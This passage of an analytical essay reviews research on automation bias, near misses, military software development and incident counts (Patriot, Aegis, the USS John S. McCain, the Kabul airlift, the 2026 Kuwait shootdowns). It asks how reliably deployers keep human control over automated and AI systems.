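*Demonstrating the Effect of Context on the Information Processing* describes studies in which Leonard Adelman, a researcher at George Mason University, tested experienced Patriot officers in the Army's simulator at Fort Bliss. Officers given the same facts about an aircraft in a different order sometimes reached different conclusions. The latest fact counted for more unless they could explain it away, in which case their first impression prevailed. An officer who first saw an aircraft in a safe corridor might dismiss a later turn as a pilot avoiding something, whereas one who saw the turn first might think the aircraft was using the corridor as cover. Two-person teams showed the same pattern. In combat, the order depends on when the radar and the IFF equipment produce each fact, so whether a person overrides the computer may depend partly on luck.

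*Examining the effects of communication training and team composition* (Adelman, Christian and colleagues, 1998) tested whether communication training would improve Patriot teams' decisions, five years before Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft. The training sometimes improved how the teams communicated, but not how accurately they identified aircraft. Teams that had spent more hours working together performed better on the kind of identification they routinely practised, but not when they faced conflicting information about an unknown aircraft, as the Vincennes's crew had. This weakens the case of a deployer that points to its crews' experience, since an override matters most in unusual cases.

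In the mid-1980s, Chinnis, Cohen and Bresnick ran a simulation for the Army, described in *Human and Computer Task Allocation in Air Defense Systems*. People working with the computer outperformed full automation when there were few targets, and when the people had information that the computer lacked. Both conditions arguably held in Iraq in 2003. Missile attacks were few, and commanders knew that many friendly aircraft were flying, though not all the crews that fired had that information available.

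### Advice from AI systems

The aids in the older experiments followed simple rules. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested trust in AI with a representative sample of 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants decided whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. They could then change their answer after receiving advice from a human analyst or an AI system, which the researchers described as either highly tested or not.

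People who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those who knew a little relied on it too much, and this over-reliance levelled off among those who knew most. A short introductory course could therefore move an organization's staff from mild distrust to overconfidence. However, the survey compared different people at one time, so it does not show that any individual passes through these stages. The participants were also members of the public with no aircraft or lives at stake.

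Doctors with 20 hours of AI training still did worse when an AI gave them bad advice. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues (2025) gave 44 doctors in Pakistan six written cases with diagnostic advice from ChatGPT. For half the doctors, the researchers had deliberately put errors into the advice on three cases. Those doctors averaged 73%, compared with 85% for the rest, although they were free to ignore the advice.

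In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) tested whether people would check an AI assistant's advice more carefully if they had something to gain. Participants solved short reasoning puzzles with an assistant that the researchers had secretly set to give right or wrong answers. In the first experiment, accuracy was 25 percentage points higher than when participants worked alone if the assistant was right, and 15 points lower if it was wrong. In a later experiment, paying participants for correct answers and telling them how they had done improved their results, but wrong advice still lowered their accuracy, so they were not reliable supervisors even then. An employee supervising someone else's machine usually has less to gain from each correct answer than these participants did.

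The effort of correcting an AI system also affects how well people supervise it. In *Bias in the Loop* (Beck et al., 2025), 2,784 people checked AI suggestions about images. Requiring them to supply a correction for each error they flagged made them more likely to accept wrong suggestions. A deployer might easily introduce the same problem by asking for a written reason for every override.

Outside the laboratory, people tend to loosen their supervision of AI agents as they get used to them. Anthropic (2026) reported in *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* that new users of its coding agent let it work without step-by-step approval in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users. They seem to have moved from approving each action to stepping in when something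 looked wrong, which could be sensible. However, interruptions reflect only the problems that users noticed, and Skitka's students did worst on problems they failed to notice.

### Near misses and the people who decide

The people who decide to field a system also have to interpret its warnings. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) describes how Jon McNeill, then Tesla's president, tried out Autopilot in the weeks before its first fatal American crash in 2016. He wrote in an email that he got "so comfortable under Autopilot that I ended up blowing by exits" while absorbed in emails and calls. He admitted that this was not a recommended use, but he was praising the system. He had experienced the lapse of attention that made Autopilot dangerous, and because nothing bad had happened, he took it as a sign of quality.

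Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley of Georgetown University tested whether people generally react like this. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (2008), they asked students, NASA staff and space contractors to judge a fictional manager who, short of time, had skipped a review and left a possible design flaw uninvestigated. The manager made the same decisions in all three versions of the story. In the first, the spacecraft worked without trouble. In the second, the flaw caused a problem, but the mission survived because the sun happened to be in the right place. In the third, the sun was in the wrong place and the spacecraft was lost. Participants rated the manager about as highly after the near miss as after the trouble-free mission, and much lower after the loss.

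In another experiment, participants ran a simulated Mars rover and had to decide whether to drive on when a severe storm was almost certain. They knew the storm would have a 40% chance of wrecking the wheels. Dillon and Tinsley told half of them that the rover had come through earlier storms undamaged. Three quarters of that group chose to drive, compared with 13% of the others.

Surviving a few storms is only weak evidence that the wheels are stronger than the engineers thought, since a rover with a 40% risk in each storm would get through three storms about 22% of the time. More importantly, participants in both groups still put the risk at 40%, so the earlier escapes had made the same risk feel more acceptable.

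This is a serious problem for Brooks and Garfinkel's shared expectation that small failures will warn organizations before large ones happen. A near miss can warn only someone who regards it as a failure. Managers who judge by results will count it as a success, promote the person responsible and become more willing to run the same risk. The flight on which a third pilot saved a Lion Air 737 MAX could have warned Boeing and the airline, but the records described an aircraft with some faults that had landed safely in Jakarta.

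The normalization of deviance that Vaughan described at NASA developed over years, under pressure to launch. Dillon and Tinsley's experiments produced something similar in individuals within minutes, with no budget, rival or career at stake. Removing commercial pressure might therefore not be enough to make an organization learn from its near misses.

People do respond to some near misses. In *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012) found that people took fewer precautions against hurricanes after reading about a near miss described as a disaster that did not happen, but more when it was described as a disaster that almost happened. In *Airline Safety Improvement Through Experience with Near-Misses*, Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley (2016) found a similar difference in American airline records from 1990 to 2007. Airlines improved after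 accidents, whether their own or other airlines', and after near misses in which the danger was obvious, but not after incidents that gave no clear sign of serious danger. These findings support the weak version of the self-interest argument, though a fault like Knight Capital's Power Peg gives little sign of danger until it is triggered.

### Training, accountability and displays

Deployers can reduce some of these errors. Skitka found that students who learned about automation bias beforehand followed 2.59 of the six wrong instructions on average, compared with 3.84 after ordinary training. Telling students that they must check the aid's instructions made no significant difference, and neither did displaying the word "Verify" beside each one. None of these measures reduced the number of events that students missed when the aid failed to announce them.

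*Accountability and Automation Bias* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 2000) later found that students made fewer errors of both kinds when they had to answer for their overall performance or accuracy. Mosier and colleagues tried the same approach with professional pilots and found no significant effect. Pilots who already felt accountable checked the automation more and made fewer errors, but they may have been more careful people to begin with. Pilots answer for their flying every day, so an experimenter's reminder probably added little. If so, more penalties may do little good in jobs where operators already take responsibility seriously.

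Practicing a task by hand helps people notice when automation fails silently. In *Effects of Adaptive Task Allocation on Monitoring of Automated Systems* (1996), Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy returned the monitoring task to human control for ten minutes midway through a session. Participants then caught more of the automation's failures after it took over again, much as Bainbridge had hoped.

Better displays can also help, but improving supervision of the most obvious threat may weaken it elsewhere. *Real-Time Expert System Interfaces, Cognitive Processes, and Task Performance* (1993) tested screens that directed operators to the cases most in need of attention. Operators did worse on less critical but still important cases than when they chose for themselves where to look.

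### From students to crews and boards

Skitka's students had two five-minute practice runs and earned course credit whatever happened to their simulated aircraft. Real crews have months of training and may die if they make a mistake, which might make them much more reliable than the students. But their equipment usually fails far less often than the aid in the experiment, which was wrong on 12 events out of 100, and rare failures give operators less reason to stay alert and less practice in catching errors. Because these differences have opposite effects, the 41% figure shouldn't be applied to a real control room. The general pattern is better supported, because airline pilots and doctors also followed bad advice, and experienced Patriot teams also struggled with unusual cases.

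The evidence is weaker for boards of directors. Dillon and Tinsley's participants included NASA staff, but each participant judged a short written story alone. A board can discuss a decision for weeks, commission tests and hire outside experts. It also has much more at stake than the participants did. But directors work from summaries that other people write, and they can't learn anything from a near miss if those summaries omit the important details, as the Lion Air captain's report did.

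## Comparisons and counts across many systems

Researchers have compared cases in depth or counted accidents to find out whether the same causes recur across organizations and how often deployers lose control. Experiments on how people respond to a machine cannot answer either question, nor can the investigation of a single accident.

### Accidents that begin in software development

Jeffrey Ding's *Machine Failing*, the most developed comparison, argues that many military accidents begin years before a system enters service, because the people who will operate it have little say in its design. Ding blames waterfall development, in which a contractor sets the requirements and then designs, writes, tests and delivers the software in that order. He cites a study of military aviation mishaps which found that developers make 70 to 90% of the decisions that matter for safety while still settling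 the basic concept.

Designers who seldom meet operators tend to produce confusing controls. They also miss dangers that an operator could have pointed out, such as that a Patriot crew might leave its computer running for a long time. When operators find a fault in late testing, fixing it may cost too much. Hawley, the Army psychologist, told Ding about an early Patriot control panel so sensitive that an insect landing on it could change the settings. The Army fielded the panel anyway because it had already spent so much on it.

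If Ding is right, an army can strongly want a safe system and still lack two of the four conditions the self-interest argument needs, because it doesn't learn of the faults early enough and can't afford to correct them later. He thinks waterfall development survives partly because it suits large contractors, who might otherwise lose work to more flexible competitors. Many procurement officials have also spent their careers with it.

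Normal accident theory and high-reliability theory mostly consider what an organization does after it acquires a system. To distinguish his explanation from theirs, Ding looked for faults that people already knew about, that did not arise from complexity, and that better training would not have fixed. He also asked whether development had created the complexity or operator burden that the older theories emphasize. He traced each case through interviews, declassified documents and the archive of an online forum on computer risks. He chose the Vincennes, the 2003 Patriot shootdowns and a collision at sea as his accident cases because other scholars had treated them as typical examples of the rival theories.

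### The collision of the USS John S. McCain

On 21 August 2017, the American destroyer USS John S. McCain turned suddenly to port near the Strait of Malacca and collided with an oil tanker. Ten sailors died, the most in any US Navy collision for four decades.

About an hour earlier, the captain had switched the ship's computerized steering system to its backup mode. This let sailors at different stations take over the steering, and they became confused about which station controlled which propeller. Their touch screens also gave them less physical feedback than mechanical throttles would have. The captain was used to the backup mode partly because he could not understand some of the automated functions during sea trials, but it lacked safeguards built into the normal mode.

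Sailors told Navy investigators that they regularly switched off the touch screen to avoid moving the rudder by accident. They also ignored fault warnings because the display was hard to read. The sailors who knew about these problems had not chosen the equipment. The Navy had announced the contract with Northrop Grumman in 2008, and nobody consulted the Navy's own specialists in how people use machines during the modernization.

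Ding accepts that the older theories explain part of this accident. The strait is one of the busiest in the world, the crew had too little training on the system, and the NTSB found the sailors on the bridge "acutely fatigued". But he argues that the manuals were too poor for even a good crew to master the system, and that the trouble with touch screens was predictable. Both points are convincing, but they don't show whether a rested, well-trained crew using the same screens would have hit the tanker.

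The Navy at first blamed the crew and dismissed the ship's senior officers. It later surveyed its crews, who "overwhelmingly" preferred mechanical controls, and in August 2019 it announced that Northrop Grumman would add physical throttles and simplify the screens. Ding sees no evidence that operators will take part in the redesign. That seems a little harsh, since the crews had asked for the throttles. The Navy did correct the system, as the weak version of the self-interest argument predicts, but it didn't start until two years after the accident, in which ten sailors died.

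### The Kabul airlift

Ding's fourth case went well. In August 2021, as the Taliban took over Afghanistan, the United States and its allies flew more than 120,000 people out of Kabul in 17 days. The US Air Force scheduled arrivals and departures with a planning tool from Kessel Run, its software unit, which releases tools in small steps and revises them with users. An earlier program, awarded to Lockheed Martin in 2006, had still barely involved users a decade later.

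The military planned and directed 2,627 flights during the operation, more than the tool's designers had allowed for, and the tool began to fail. Kessel Run's programmers made several repairs within 12 hours, while liaison officers told them what the planners needed. In 1991, by comparison, the corrected Patriot software reached Dhahran 15 days after the Army's Patriot office received the Israeli data.

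Ding warns that this was a single mission, and that a scheduling mistake would have been less serious than a mistaken missile launch. A scheduling mistake might, for example, have left an aircraft without a tanker to refuel it, forcing it to land in a country that would not accept its passengers. He also doubts that continual revision is right for systems such as nuclear command and control. Some Defense Department managers go further and argue that fixed requirements make software safer in general.

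### Three accidents and one success

The Kabul case differs from the accidents in too many ways to isolate the effect of the development method. The tool was built without a waterfall process, but also without an outside contractor, because Kessel Run belongs to the Air Force. Its users had hours to deal with a fault, while the Vincennes's crew had minutes, and nobody relied on it to tell friends from enemies. The favourable accounts also come largely from people involved in the work, including the general who led the mission and the head of Kessel Run.

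Ding picked his cases knowing how they had ended, which creates a more general problem. Suppose a military has 1,000 software systems and 1% fail badly regardless of how their developers worked.

| | Waterfall | Revised with users | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed badly | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Did not fail badly | 891 | 99 | 990 |
| Total | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |

A researcher who studied only the ten failures would find that nine involved waterfall development, although it made no difference to the risk. If the researcher picked three of the ten at random, there would be a 70% chance that all three involved it. Waterfall was the usual way to develop American military software in these years, so finding it in three accidents is about what one would expect whether or not it is dangerous.

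This objection is weaker against Ding's accounts of individual accidents. A missing indicator or a confusing screen can contribute to a disaster no matter how many other systems work well, and he has good evidence of how such designs came about. His cases support the claim that shutting out users contributed to these accidents much better than they support the claim that it raises the accident rate. Testing the second claim would require looking at the 990 systems that did not fail.

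All four cases are American because Ding could find witnesses and archives in the United States. Another country's military might buy software differently or hide its accidents better. Civilian failures also suggest that distance between developers and operators does not fully explain such failures. Knight Capital's own programmers wrote the code that ruined the company, and OpenAI could revise GPT-4o within days, but both companies still introduced a serious fault through an update.

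### The Army's and the Navy's ways of using similar machines

Kahn and colleagues, at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, compared organizations that had similar machines but different policies for using them. The Army's Patriot and the Navy's Aegis both have a mode in which they fire unless a person intervenes. The Army's 2002 guidance made automatic engagement Patriot's default mode. The Navy had several qualified sailors help identify each aircraft, which they could do by hand even when Aegis was in an automatic mode. The Aegis training manuals also warned that parts of the system might fail.

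Kahn and colleagues conclude that the Army leaned towards trusting the machine and the Navy towards trusting people, and that neither policy prevented disaster. The Army's Patriot crews accepted wrong classifications in 2003, and the crew of the Navy's Vincennes overlooked correct data in 1988. An organization can therefore choose which kind of mistake it is more likely to make, but may not be able to avoid both.

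The contrast between the two services is less clear than it looks. The study cites a 1991 Navy manual that told crews to get as many aircraft as possible to check a contact that did not answer an IFF request. If time was short, however, "we must assume that the contact is an enemy." This rule leaves the decision to people but has them treat a missing reply, which might be due to a broken radio, as a reason to fire. In December 2024, a month after the study came out, the crew of the Navy's Gettysburg relied on a faulty tactical picture and shot down an American jet, although the Navy was supposed to be the sceptical service. The two services also had different jobs, and an incoming ballistic missile gives a crew much less time than most aircraft do.

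Kahn and colleagues found a similar trade-off in airliners. Airbus sets limits that pilots cannot override, to protect them from their own errors, while Boeing has traditionally let pilots override the system. Both manufacturers have excellent safety records overall. MCAS departed from Boeing's usual approach, and pilots who expected to have final authority did not know about it. This suggests that changing a policy without telling the operators may be more dangerous than either policy, though the evidence is again a handful of crashes.

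### Counting deaths

The sociologist Donald MacKenzie tried to count accidents instead of choosing cases. His 1994 paper *Computer-related accidental death* estimated that about 1,100 people worldwide had died in accidents involving computers by the end of 1992, a total he regarded as very rough. He attributed more than 90% of the deaths to problems in how people and computers worked together, about 4% to physical faults such as electrical interference, and about 3% to software errors. Of the roughly 30 people killed by software errors, 28 were the soldiers at Dhahran.

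The share of deaths attributed to software depends on what counts as a software error. MacKenzie classifies the 290 deaths on Iran Air Flight 655, about a quarter of his total, under human-computer interaction because Aegis met its specification, whereas Ding would blame the specification. MCAS also did what its designers had specified, so MacKenzie's method would probably attribute few or none of the 346 deaths in the 737 MAX crashes to software errors. The small share is good evidence that coding mistakes alone rarely kill people, but it is little evidence of whether the design was sensible.

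Because a few large accidents make up so much of the total, one more airliner crash could have changed the percentages considerably. MacKenzie also could not divide the deaths by the amount of computer use, so his count does not give a rate. He thought the number might be low partly because people feared computers and were careful with them, which would make warnings about computers "self-negating prophecies". If so, the record partly supports the self-interest argument, but it also implies that deaths could rise as people become less careful.

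A list like his probably omits some accidents. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) examines a radiation-therapy machine that gave several patients massive overdoses. It calls these the most serious computer-related accidents up to then, "at least nonmilitary and admitted", and notes that details of engineering mistakes are hard to obtain because companies fear lawsuits and lost business. An article in the ILO Encyclopaedia (2011) similarly reports that most computer failures in factories injure nobody and become public only if they are of general interest.

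### Crash reports and incident databases

Newer collections are larger but still have gaps. Since June 2021, the US road-safety agency NHTSA has required companies to report many crashes in which an automated driving or driver-assistance system was on at the time or shortly before. Its first summary listed 392 crashes with driver-assistance systems over about ten months, 273 of them involving Teslas. Tesla's 70% share is partly due to many of its cars sending data to the company automatically, while some other companies may learn of a crash only when a customer complains.

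Even Tesla is unaware of many crashes involving its cars. When NHTSA closed its Autopilot investigation in 2024, it said that Tesla received data mostly from crashes severe enough to set off an airbag or a similar device. Airbags deploy in only 18% of the crashes that police record. In June 2025, NHTSA also stopped requiring companies to report driver-assistance crashes that qualified only because a vehicle needed towing, so a fall in reports after that date would not show that the systems had become safer.

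The AI Incident Database covers every kind of AI and relies mainly on news stories. Stanford University's annual AI Index used it to count 233 incidents in 2024, 56% more than in 2023. More people were using AI, and more reporters were writing about it, so the rise does not mean that a typical system became more dangerous. Many entries concern fraud or fake images, in which the software did what its user wanted, so they are not losses of control. Failures inside a company or a military seldom appear unless somebody talks to the press.

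Kahn and colleagues refer to "hundreds" of incidents in which organizations deployed automated systems without enough training, clear information or rules for their use. Careless deployment is therefore not confined to a few odd cases. But nobody collects the number of careful deployments, which is also needed to tell whether carelessness is typical.

### What ten failures would mean

Suppose there have been ten notorious failures. If organizations fielded only 20 comparable systems, half of them failed, and the strong version of the self-interest argument would be very hard to defend. If organizations fielded 20,000, one in 2,000 failed, and the argument's defenders could reasonably say that deployers nearly always keep control. The files on the ten accidents would be the same in both cases, so they can't show how often such systems fail.

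This is selection bias, the error of drawing conclusions from cases that people noticed because of how they turned out. Hidden failures can also make the failure rate look too low. If only one failure in five becomes public, ten known failures among 20,000 systems would imply 50 in all, or one for every 400 systems.

Deciding which systems to include can matter even more. Most of the 20,000 might be simple programs that nobody had reason to fear. If deployers had grounds to doubt only 40 of them, and all ten failures were among those, a quarter of the doubtful systems would have failed. That figure would do much more damage to the self-interest argument than one in 2,000. But it would still omit doubtful systems that deployers shelved, like the highway system that Google gave up. If they shelved 360, they would have held back nine times out of ten. Nobody has numbers like these for military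 systems, trading programs or AI models.

### Hindsight and the choice of whom to blame

People who know how something ended tend to think they could have predicted it. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff demonstrated this in 1975 by asking people to read about an obscure nineteenth-century war and estimate how likely various outcomes had been. When he told some of them that a particular outcome had occurred, they gave it a higher probability than the people he had not told, even when he asked them to answer as if they did not know.

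Hindsight bias makes it harder to tell a mistake from an accepted risk. Suppose engineers raise 200 concerns about a new aircraft and five of them are serious. After a crash, investigators will find the memo that described the fault, and the managers who ignored it will look as if they knew. But before the crash that memo was one of 200, and a manager who could not tell which five were serious knew less than it later appears. A good organization, though, would have had some way of finding out. Evidence gathered before an accident, such as the audit of Aegis testing, avoids this problem.

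Investigators also decide how far back to look, and many stop at the operators. According to Ding, military boards do so because the officers who staff them want to avoid implicating the senior officials who bought the equipment. After the McCain collision, the Navy dismissed officers but held nobody responsible for the software. The Army's review of the 2003 shootdowns began as the Patriot Vigilance Project, an inquiry into whether the crews had been alert and disciplined. Its researchers warned against putting too much blame on the crews only after they had extended the review to cover 20 years of Patriot's development.

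The British Post Office trusted a faulty accounting system over the people who ran its branches, and wrongfully prosecuted 736 of them. Kahn and colleagues describe this as automation bias, since it was unlikely that so many branch managers had turned to theft. But blaming the managers also spared the Post Office from admitting that it had bought a bad system. Because the managers suffered much of the harm from the system's failure, the Post Office had less reason to fix it.

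Operators make errors, and a supplier that an inquiry ignored is not necessarily at fault. But if official files contain little about suppliers, a researcher who counts causes from those files will find that suppliers seldom matter.

### Three American jets over Kuwait

Early reports can be wrong about whether a machine was to blame. On 2 March 2026, during the American war with Iran, three US Air Force F-15E fighters went down over Kuwait. All six crew members ejected and survived. US Central Command attributed the loss to "Kuwaiti air defenses" in its announcement, *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026), and said the cause was under investigation.

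Many people took this to mean missiles fired from the ground, and Kuwait has Patriot batteries. On 5 March, New Lines Magazine's *A ‘Friendly Fire’ Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI* (2026) reported a "general consensus" that a Patriot was responsible and used the incident to warn about relying on AI in weapons. The article also mentioned the possibility that a Kuwaiti F/A-18 fighter had shot down the jets, as The Wall Street Journal had reported two days earlier, citing unnamed sources.

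A video that appeared on 6 March seemed to show a Kuwaiti F/A-18 hitting one of the F-15Es from close range. Nobody had confirmed the video, but TWZ's *Kuwaiti F/A-18’s Triple Friendly Fire Shootdown Gets Stranger By The Day* (2026) judged it probably genuine. A former F/A-18 pilot told TWZ that ground controllers might have misdirected the Kuwaiti pilot, though he found even that barely plausible. He could imagine one accidental launch, but not three. According to AVweb's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Suspected in Downing of Three U.S. F-15Es*, the pilot may have been responding to Iranian drones.

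If this account is right, the incident has little to do with automatic fire, because a pilot close enough to see the other aircraft apparently launched three missiles by hand. But in that first week, anyone updating a list of aircraft that Patriot had shot down by mistake might have added three to the two from 2003, more than doubling the total. The error was tempting because the story matched what people who knew about 2003 would have expected.

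Some retellings have also presented the newer explanation with more certainty than the published evidence allows. Janes, the defence publisher, called the claim that a single F/A-18 shot down all three jets "uncorroborated". By May, Army Times' *Congressional report tallies 42 US aircraft lost or damaged* (2026) stated it as fact. In September, Valduga's *Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo* (2026) said that public information still did not fully explain the misidentification. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Aircraft Combat Losses in Operation Epic Fury* (2026), updated on 5 October, cited only Central Command's report of friendly fire and warned that attributions might change. Neither government appears to have published a final finding.

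Investigators can sometimes correct the first account much faster. When an American F-16 went down near Oman on 4 December 2026, President Trump said that something might have hit it or it might have had a mechanical problem. The next day, Gordon (2026) reported in *Friendly Fire Believed Responsible for Downed F-16 Near Iran* that people familiar with the initial review suspected another American fighter. By 6 December, Central Command's preliminary investigation had blamed "incorrect targeting by another U.S. aircraft", according to CBS News' *Downing of U.S. F-16 fighter jet near Strait of Hormuz* (2026). That finding does not establish whether the pilot, the aircraft's sensors or information from someone else caused the mistake.
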